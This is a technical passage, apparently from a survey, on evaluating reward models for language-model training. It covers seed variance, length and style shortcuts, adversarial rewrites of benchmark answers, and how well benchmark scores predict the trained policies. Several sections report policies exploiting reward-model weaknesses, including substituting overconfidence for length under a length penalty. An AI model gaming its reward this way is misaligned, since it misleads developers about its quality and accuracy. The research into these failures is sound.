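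The spread also depends on how close the answers are. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compares eight versions of a 410-million-parameter language model that differ in their seed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the noise between seeds was about twice the level expected from chance alone. The paper attributes this to wrong options to which the model assigns nearly as much probability as the right one, so that small changes reverse the choice. The same probably happens with preference pairs that contain subtle errors, so a spread measured on easy pairs should not be used in the formula for a harder benchmark.

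### Why two papers disagree about the main source of noise

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and tested it on 1,000 questions. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They conclude that training variance is about twice as large as item-sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. Bhat and colleagues conclude the opposite, that item sampling is the dominant source of uncertainty. When they ran one model three times with different seeds, the standard deviation was between 0.09 and 0.42 points, depending on the task.

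Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained the model with each seed, so the weights differed between runs. Bhat and colleagues ran the same finished model each time with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the seed could change almost nothing. They acknowledge this and do not present these runs as a measure of training variance. Their conclusion holds for comparisons of finished models but not of training methods.

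The "twice as large" figure seems to come from comparing the 7.7-point range of three scores with the ±3.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times that. Because there were only three runs, the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the lower end is above 1.7, so the conclusion still holds for this configuration.

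The 4.4-point figure should not be applied to ordinary reward models. Two of the three runs nearly tied. The third scored lower and failed to produce the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. A reward model with a linear head has no answer format to get wrong, and the spreads that Eisenstein and colleagues measured were much smaller. A judge that writes out its verdict could fail as the Greek model did, so anyone training one should record how often each run produces an unreadable verdict.

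A statistically significant result from a single run can reverse when the model is retrained with a different seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured a "dependence gap", which is intended to show whether a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. The gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with a reward for faithful reasoning. All six results were statistically significant within their own runs, so the second and third accuracy runs, taken alone, would have supported opposite conclusions.

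A comparison of training methods therefore has to account for variation between both seeds and test items. With five seeds per method and a spread of 0.7 points, the seeds contribute a standard error of about 0.4 points to the difference. If the paired item error is 0.9 points, as in the example with 90 disagreements, adding test pairs will reduce the overall error more than adding seeds. A bootstrap can combine the two sources of error. In each round, the researcher draws runs with replacement from each method, draws one set of prompts for all the runs, and recalculates the difference between the averages. With only three or four runs per method, the resampling will understate the variation between seeds, so the interval will be too narrow.

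## Testing whether length and style explain the score

One reward model can score higher than another by far more than chance would explain and still be no better at judging quality. If the chosen answers in a preference dataset are usually the longer ones, a model can order most pairs correctly just by scoring longer answers higher. Other surface features, such as bullet points, headings, a cheerful opening or an apology, can also predict the label without reflecting quality.

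Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data cannot reveal that a reward model relies on length. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 70% of a dataset's pairs. A random split puts about the same share in the training and test sets, so a model that always prefers the longer answer scores about 70% on both. More seeds or more pairs from that source would give about the same score. If the chosen answer were longer in only 30% of pairs from another source, the model would score 30% there. More generally, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the features that people intend to reward from those that merely accompany them in the training data. A model that relies on the accompanying features loses accuracy only on data where they no longer predict the label.

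### Score the test without reading it

The first check, which doesn't need the reward model, is to pick the longer answer in every pair, count ties as half a point, and record the accuracy. The same check works for anything else a program can count, such as bullet points, bold text or exclamation marks. A more thorough version fits a logistic regression to all these counts on the training pairs and scores it on the test pairs. A reward model could reach the same accuracy by relying on length and style alone.

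A rule that checks only formatting could score 100% on the mathematics subset of RewardBench. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every chosen solution in that subset puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer".

Length is a poor guide to which answer is preferred across RewardBench as a whole. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a shorter one. The percentages are consistent with 885 pairs in the first group and 1,210 in the second, so always picking the longer answer would be right about 42% of the time when the lengths differ.

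The next step is to test whether the reward model needs the prompt, by scoring each pair of answers again with the same prompt from another item, or with no prompt. If the model was judging how well the answers fit the question, accuracy should fall towards 50%. If accuracy stays high, the answers alone are enough to predict the label. This isn't always a flaw, since a solution with an arithmetic error is wrong whatever the question was.

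Safety tests are especially easy to pass without using the prompt. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes 284 harmful requests, for which the correct answer is a refusal, and 157 harmless requests that only sound alarming. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would be right on 64% of these prompts, and on 100% if the test included only the harmful requests.

### A search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2

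A researcher who checks only familiar features will miss unfamiliar ones. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read examples without their labels, propose surface patterns, and write each pattern as a short program that could be run on every answer. They kept a pattern only if it was significantly associated with the label in one part of the data and again in another, after correcting for the number of patterns tried. They applied this search to each domain of RewardBench 2.

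| Domain | Pattern in the answer | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47 |
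| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – | – |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label, chosen or rejected, for answers with and without a pattern. Precision is the share of answers with the pattern that have the label. In most domains only one answer in four is correct, so a pattern unrelated to quality would have a precision of about 25% for chosen answers and 75% for rejected ones. The 82% precision for long answers in Focus is only 7 points above chance. Short answers are more informative, because the odds ratio and precision together imply that answers of 300 words or fewer are correct about 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

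Ravuru and Srivastava say that their search recovers known biases of reward models, but for length the pattern is reversed. Reward models usually favour long answers, while in Focus and Ties the long answers tend to be wrong. The usual bias would therefore lower a model's score in these domains, and a preference for short answers would inflate it.

The large odds ratios in Safety also need careful interpretation. The correct answer in this domain is a refusal, and refusals tend to contain apologies, so the pattern partly reflects what the label is meant to measure. The researchers make a similar point about film reviews, where words such as "excellent" predict a positive label because they express approval. The Safety score can't show whether a reward model detects the refusal itself or only the apology. A researcher could test this by adding answers that apologise and then comply, and refusals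 that don't apologise.

A reward model also may not use a pattern that appears in the test data, and this search involved no reward models. In a separate experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava edited patterns out of the text and checked whether two trained classifiers' predictions changed. Three patterns affected one classifier but not the other. The pattern with the highest odds ratio had no detectable effect on either, although that test had only 27 examples.

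Precise instruction following was the only domain where no pattern survived. It may contain no simple cue, perhaps because all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. But the domain has only 160 prompts, and the search could find only patterns that fit in a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the domain lacks cues or has cues that their programs cannot express.

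### Split accuracy by length

The checks so far mostly concern the test. We can check whether a particular reward model relies on length by splitting the pairs according to whether the chosen answer is longer, then calculating accuracy for each group. The following example uses an invented model that scores 75%.

| Pairs | Number | Ordered correctly | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 600 | 570 | 95 |
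| Chosen answer shorter | 400 | 180 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75 |

When the better answer is shorter, this model does slightly worse than chance. Its overall score depends heavily on how often the chosen answer is the longer one. On a test where that is true of only 30% of pairs, the same two accuracies would give an overall score of 60%. A model that scored 75% in both groups would score 75% on any mix of pairs.

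Shinoda and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind in FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. On RewardBench it scored 95.1% when the chosen answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap alone does not prove a length bias, because pairs with a short chosen answer might be harder. But difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because GRM, a smaller reward model, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same two groups. Always picking the longer answer would score below chance on RewardBench, so a model can favour longer answers even on a benchmark that does not reward doing so.

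The same split works for other features, but some groups will be tiny, so evaluators should report each group's size with its accuracy. When the rejected answer had more bold text, every model and correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested scored either 66.67% or 100%, which is consistent with a group of only three pairs. If a benchmark has several domains, evaluators should also split the pairs within each domain, because preferred answers may tend to be longer in one domain and shorter in another. Length can also determine most of a domain's score, as it did for the linear heads on multimodal safety pairs.

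### Rewrite the answers and count flipped preferences

Splitting the test pairs by length compares different pairs, which may also differ in other ways. An evaluator can instead compare each pair with a rewritten version of itself, changing the wording or format of both answers in the same way while keeping their meaning. The evaluator then scores the rewritten answers and counts how often the reward model changes its preference.

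Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench. Some were ordinary, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Others were designed to mislead the models, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the incorrect one. They tested seven of the best reward models that output a score and three language models that act as judges. Every type of model lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. The scoring model that led on the original test no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations. When the researchers swapped the two answer formats in the mathematics subset, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Accuracy of 73% suggests that the model had learned something besides the answer formats, either about the mathematics or some other cue.

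For a reward model that they trained in the standard way, the average drops were:

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy (%) | Drop after paraphrasing (points) | Drop after other transformations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

The paraphrasing column is the most relevant to everyday use. A reward model that fails on hostile comments in code has a real weakness, but ordinary answers may never expose it. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and people checked them only on a small scale, so some of the drop may come from changes in meaning. Anyone repeating the test should have people compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals.

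A drop in accuracy also understates how many preferences change, because some flips correct earlier mistakes. If 90 pairs in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points even though 13% of preferences have flipped. Reporting both counts is better.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterfactual version of the test during training. It applies simple rules to neutralise the formatting, wordiness or stock phrases of the chosen answer, and leaves the prompt and rejected answer unchanged. It then measures how far the margin moves and gives less weight to training pairs whose margins depend heavily on style. This is a harsher test than rewriting both answers, because the rejected one keeps any stylistic advantage it had. The formula also counts a flip whenever the new margin is negative, even if it was negative before the edit, so a researcher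 using it for evaluation should count only pairs where the sign changes.

The timing of the measurement made a large difference. A reward model based on Qwen3 4B averaged 69.0% on RM-Bench with ordinary training, 66.4% when sensitivity was measured once before training, and 73.1% when the measurements were updated throughout training. A pair that looks risky in the data may not mislead the model, and the model can start relying on a cue only later in training, so the final reward model needs its own check.

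### Cross content with style

RM-Bench combines style with correctness by design. Its three versions of each answer are short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In a simplified picture, let $c$ be the part of the margin that comes from content and $b$ the bonus that the reward model gives to the more elaborate style. It orders a pair correctly when

$$c+b>0\ \text{(easy)},\qquad c>0\ \text{(normal)},\qquad c-b>0\ \text{(hard)}.$$

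A rule that always picks the more elaborate style, and guesses when the styles match, would score 100%, 50% and 0%. Its average is 50%, so the average alone cannot distinguish it from random guessing.

The best reward model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%. On hard pairs it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding. In one example, another reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a vague closing clause to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

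These results date from 2024, and the best models have improved a lot since. A later Skywork model averages 96.0%, so it must score at least 88% on hard pairs. Ordinary training can still produce a strong style bias. The standard Qwen3 4B reward model in the *DynaCF* experiments scored 91.3% on easy pairs and 41.3% on hard ones.

A model that prefers short, plain answers also does well on hard pairs, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs, far above the Skywork model, but only 57.5% on easy ones. The difference between easy and hard accuracy indicates the direction and size of the bias. Accuracy on normal pairs gives the best estimate of how well the model judges content.

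### Training on half of each answer

Surface cues may also be concentrated in one part of an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only an initial fraction of the tokens in both answers of every training pair. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full answers (%) | First 50% (%) | First 40% (%) | First 25% (%) |
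|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preferences | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow preferences | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written and labelled by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

Truncating every answer to half its length barely changed the result on three datasets and improved it on the fourth. Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal separating good answers from bad is concentrated near the beginning. They warn that training on truncated answers may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

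However, the category scores changed much more than the totals. With the Skywork data, cutting answers to 40% of their length lowered accuracy on Chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on Reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. The model trained on the shortened answers learned different preferences that happened to earn about the same total. The experiment also doesn't show that the reward models had learned only superficial cues, because the opening of an answer often shows whether it refuses, misunderstands the question or takes a sensible approach. Cutting both answers by the same proportion also leaves the longer one longer, so any length cue remains.

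The experiment shows that a RewardBench score is weak evidence that a reward model has learned to judge whole answers. A developer who cares about mistakes near the end of an answer, such as a wrong conclusion after a sound argument, needs test pairs that differ only in that part.

### When length and refusals reflect quality

A common reply is that features such as length and refusal sometimes deserve a reward. A request for a detailed explanation calls for a longer answer than a request for a name, and some prompts should be refused. Removing the effect of these features entirely would then remove part of what the reward model is supposed to measure.

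Shinoda and colleagues test this reply well by comparing FsfairX with two versions that correct its scores for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty for every character, while the other estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that estimate.

| Version of FsfairX | RewardBench, chosen longer (%) | RewardBench, chosen shorter (%) | RM-Bench, easy (%) | RM-Bench, normal (%) | RM-Bench, hard (%) | RM-Bench, average (%) |
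|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Estimated correction | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

On RewardBench, both corrections look like clear improvements. They lower accuracy by 1.7 points when the chosen answer is longer and raise it by 7 to 8 points when it is shorter. On RM-Bench, the estimated correction goes much too far. It raises accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points and lowers it on easy pairs by 29, so the model now scores the plainer answer higher. Average accuracy is unchanged, and accuracy on normal pairs falls slightly. The results on hard pairs alone would have looked like a large improvement.

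The reply is therefore right about crude corrections, but it doesn't justify ignoring the bias. The fixed penalty improved both the RM-Bench average and accuracy on normal pairs, where style gives neither answer an advantage. A sensible standard is that a reward model should respond to length only when the prompt makes length useful. Testing this requires both prompts that ask for detail and prompts that ask for brevity.

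Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on the original RewardBench fell in all four categories, with the largest drop, 5.7 points, in Safety. On the transformed version of the benchmark, it was more accurate than the standard model in every category except Safety. Some of the standard model's higher accuracy on the original test probably came from wording that the paraphrases changed.

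### Suppressing one feature can strengthen another

A policy may still exploit something else after a successful correction for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Llama 3.2 3B against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four seeds.

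The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Length and confidence are both correlated with the reward, and when length is penalised, the policy increases its reward through confidence instead. A simpler explanation is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a policy penalised for length may drop them even if the reward model doesn't score confidence higher. The experiment doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Under either one, someone who measured only length would have concluded that the correction worked.

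Retesting the corrected reward model on the same answers would not reveal the problem. A typical correction replaces the score with

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $g$ is the coefficient on length when one regresses the scores on all the features being tracked. On the answers used to estimate $g$, the new coefficient on length is zero by construction, and the coefficients on the other features haven't changed. After optimisation the policy writes different answers, on which both statements can be false.

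Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of test answers can be identical whether a correction removes a bias, shifts it to another feature, or overcorrects and makes the policy worse. This holds for accuracy and every other measure computed on those answers, even if the researcher knows the true quality of each answer. They examined 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none was reported with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

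They recommend testing a correction on answers from at least two policies, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. A developer who corrects for length can run a smaller version of this test by selecting best-of-16 answers with the original and the corrected reward model, then comparing how accurate the selected answers are and how often they express doubt.

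## How well test accuracy predicts the trained model's performance

Developers who choose a reward model by its test accuracy assume that a higher score leads to a better policy. Researchers test this by optimising the same policy with reward models of different accuracy, then correlating the accuracy of each reward model with the quality of the resulting answers. Published correlations range from below zero to above 0.9.

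The correlation between test accuracy and the trained model's performance depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment. It is higher across a set of reward models that includes some very poor ones than across a set of similar, good ones. If the policy already answers most questions correctly, no reward model can do much better than another. The correlation also differs between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. A benchmark predicts better when its labels are based on the same qualities as the final measure of performance.

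Most studies report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. A few extreme reward models can raise the Pearson correlation a lot while barely changing the Spearman correlation.

### Ten reward models trained on flipped labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) is the most tightly controlled study. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Because nobody can collect human scores for every answer, they used each model in turn as a stand-in for human preferences and tested the other nine against it, which gave 90 pairings. In each pairing, accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs on which the tested model agrees with the stand-in.

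They then optimised a policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, with best-of-1,280 and with PPO, and calculated how much of the possible improvement each tested reward model delivered:

$$\text{share of possible gain}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average score that the standard gives a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the tested reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the standard itself. If the average score is 1.0 for the starting policy, 3.0 for the policy optimised with the tested reward model and 5.0 for the policy optimised with the standard, the share is 0.5.

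The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Always choosing the most accurate reward model gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. The value would be 1 if that model always produced the best policy and 0.5 if it always produced the second best.

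The PPO correlation is less certain than it looks. Both main results come from runs without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 for the same reward models, also without a penalty, so repeating the PPO runs can apparently change the result by 0.13. With penalties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the correlation was 0.50, 0.67 and 0.63. They conclude that a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable. That is plausible, since a penalty keeps the policy closer to where it started, but the differences are not much larger than the 0.13 between the two sets of runs without a penalty.

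The design also favours finding that accuracy predicts performance, because the ten reward models share a backbone and a recipe and differ mainly in how noisy their labels were. When the researchers varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy correlated much less with best-of-N performance than in a comparison of backbones of different sizes. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data may have been too alike.

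### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues also used their ten reward models to compare different kinds of test set. For best-of-N, accuracy was a better predictor when the test prompts matched the task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other categories. With PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with results in mathematics, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training.

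Whether the test answers came from the policy itself made surprisingly little difference to how well test accuracy predicted performance. For best-of-N, on-policy pairs gave a correlation of 0.64, slightly lower than pairs written by three other models (0.68 to 0.70). For PPO, they gave 0.65, slightly higher than the others (0.53 to 0.60). The standard deviations are about 0.04, so most of these differences are too small to mean much.

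The quality of the two answers in a pair had a larger effect. Accuracy on pairs with a very good answer and a middling one best predicted PPO results, while accuracy on pairs with a middling answer and a poor one best predicted best-of-N results. PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, so it depends more on whether the reward model can tell good answers from very good ones.

Having more answers per prompt raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 for both best-of-N and PPO with a single pair per prompt to 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO with five answers, which make ten pairs. If the total number of answers is fixed, more answers per prompt are generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrinks as the test grows. The case for more answers per prompt is weaker when a developer pays for every human comparison. In a simulation with noisy annotators and a fixed number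 of comparisons, extra answers helped best-of-N up to a point and made no significant difference for PPO.

### Human votes on the finished policies

That study used a reward model as its standard. Frick and colleagues used human votes instead to check their benchmark, PPE. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each of nine reward models to choose preferred answers, which gave them nine sets of training pairs for DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine resulting policies and three unmodified models in 12,190 blind votes. The table combines two sets of results from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's own account of the study.

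| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, hard prompts (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 |
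| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting model, scored 1178 without any further training, so training with four of the nine reward models produced policies no better than the starting model. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

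Of all the measures that Frick and colleagues calculated on the human votes, plain accuracy predicted the Arena scores best. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. They also report that, among these top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the performance of the trained policies.

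However, nine policies is a small sample. The Pearson correlation between the two columns in the table is 0.71, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, and it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. The negative result for RewardBench comes from the same nine policies and is probably just as fragile.

Accuracy on votes also had two advantages in this study. Visitors to the same website supplied both the benchmark's labels and the final judgements of the trained models, so a reward model that had learned their tastes would do well on both. And DPO trained each policy on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, which gave the policy less opportunity to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. LMArena acknowledges that other measures may be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

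### Best-of-16 and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran by far the largest best-of-N study, with 113 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each reward model selected one. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of its selected answers across the seven tests was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

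The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. They also tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much. The correlation is therefore likely to be below 0.87 for a developer with a strong policy and easy tasks. *ToolRM* (2025), which covers language models that call software tools, found a similar dependence on the policy. With 11 reward models and best-of-32 sampling, the correlation averaged 0.84 but ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 across six policies.

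Malik and colleagues then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as a comparable policy trained with DPO (60.3). The three reward models trained on reversed preferences scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The bad reward models could therefore be identified by their RewardBench 2 scores, but the PPO results levelled off above a benchmark score of about 50.

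### Nine good reward models

The nine good reward models show how well the benchmark can rank them for PPO. Rank 1 is the highest score, and $d$ is the difference between the two ranks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPO result | Benchmark rank | PPO rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 |
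| 5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 8 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 8 | 1 | 49 |
| 9 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 9 | 4 | 25 |

The squared differences sum to 159.5, so the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times159.5}{9\times80}\approx-0.33.$$

Without reward model 9, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.28, and the reward model with the best PPO result has the lowest benchmark score of the remaining eight. For best-of-N, the rank correlation across all nine reward models is 0.61.

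The correlation of −0.33 between benchmark score and PPO results is based on nine reward models, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.4, so it does not show that a higher benchmark score makes PPO results worse. A study would need about 47 reward models, and a PPO run for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4.

The PPO results are also too close together to rank reliably. Reward models 4 and 7 have the same backbone, training data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two-thirds of the whole range, so much of the ordering could be noise. Each PPO result also comes from the best checkpoint across runs with various settings, which may hide whether a reward model works with almost any settings or needs careful tuning.

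Even a real relationship looks weaker in a narrow group. Statisticians call this restricted range. If the correlation is $r$ in a full group, and a subgroup's benchmark scores have $u$ times the standard deviation of the full group's, the expected correlation in the subgroup is

$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}},$$

assuming a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. Together with the three that learned reversed preferences, the nine good reward models have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 19 points on the benchmark. The nine alone have a standard deviation of 6 points, so $u$ is 0.31 and the expected correlation is about 0.5. The observed Pearson correlation is −0.26, with an interval that reaches up to about 0.5. The difference is a hint that PPO results really do level off, but nine reward models cannot settle it.

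### Reward models from another family

The remaining five of the 17 reward models had high benchmark scores, from 65.6 to 72.9, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 58.5. Three used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model, as their backbone. The other two had a Tulu backbone but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, barely improved on the starting policy.

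All three rows have the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, so comparing the rows isolates the effect of the backbone.

| Backbone | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

The Llama backbone raised the benchmark score by about 10 points and slightly improved best-of-N, but lowered the PPO result by about 3.5 points. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reran PPO with a weaker drift penalty. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model.

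That seems sensible, though the evidence comes from three Llama-based reward models and one starting policy. "Family" is also meant narrowly here, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The team did not test more distant backbones in PPO because it is complicated to use a reward model whose tokenizer differs from the policy's. A mismatch isn't always harmful, at least with DPO. In LMArena's study, training a Llama model with InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best policy.

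The mismatched reward models also show how much a correlation depends on which ones a researcher includes. The published scores give these results for PPO:

| Reward models included | Number | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| All except the three trained on reversed preferences | 14 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Same family and prompts as the policy | 12 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Same family and prompts, without the reversed three | 9 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

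Someone could use this experiment to argue that higher RewardBench 2 scores strongly predict better PPO results, are unrelated to them, or predict worse ones. A published correlation therefore means little without a plot or table of the individual reward models.

### Two studies from 2026

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. Its alternative to label accuracy, the fidelity score, gives credit only if the judge picks the right answer and its explanation matches a reference explanation. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decides whether the two match. The researchers used seven judges to train Qwen3 8B with PPO and averaged each policy's results over eight tests.

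The table shows Pearson correlations with those averages. The last two columns leave out one judge, RRM-32B, and are calculated from the other six judges' published scores.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy, 7 judges | Fidelity, 7 judges | Label accuracy, 6 judges | Fidelity, 6 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

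With all seven judges included, the fidelity score seems to predict the trained model's performance far better than label accuracy does, but much of that advantage comes from RRM-32B. Its accuracy is within 0.6 points of Qwen3 14B's on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it collapsed during training, while the one trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving. The fidelity score was some indication of this difference, since on HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B.

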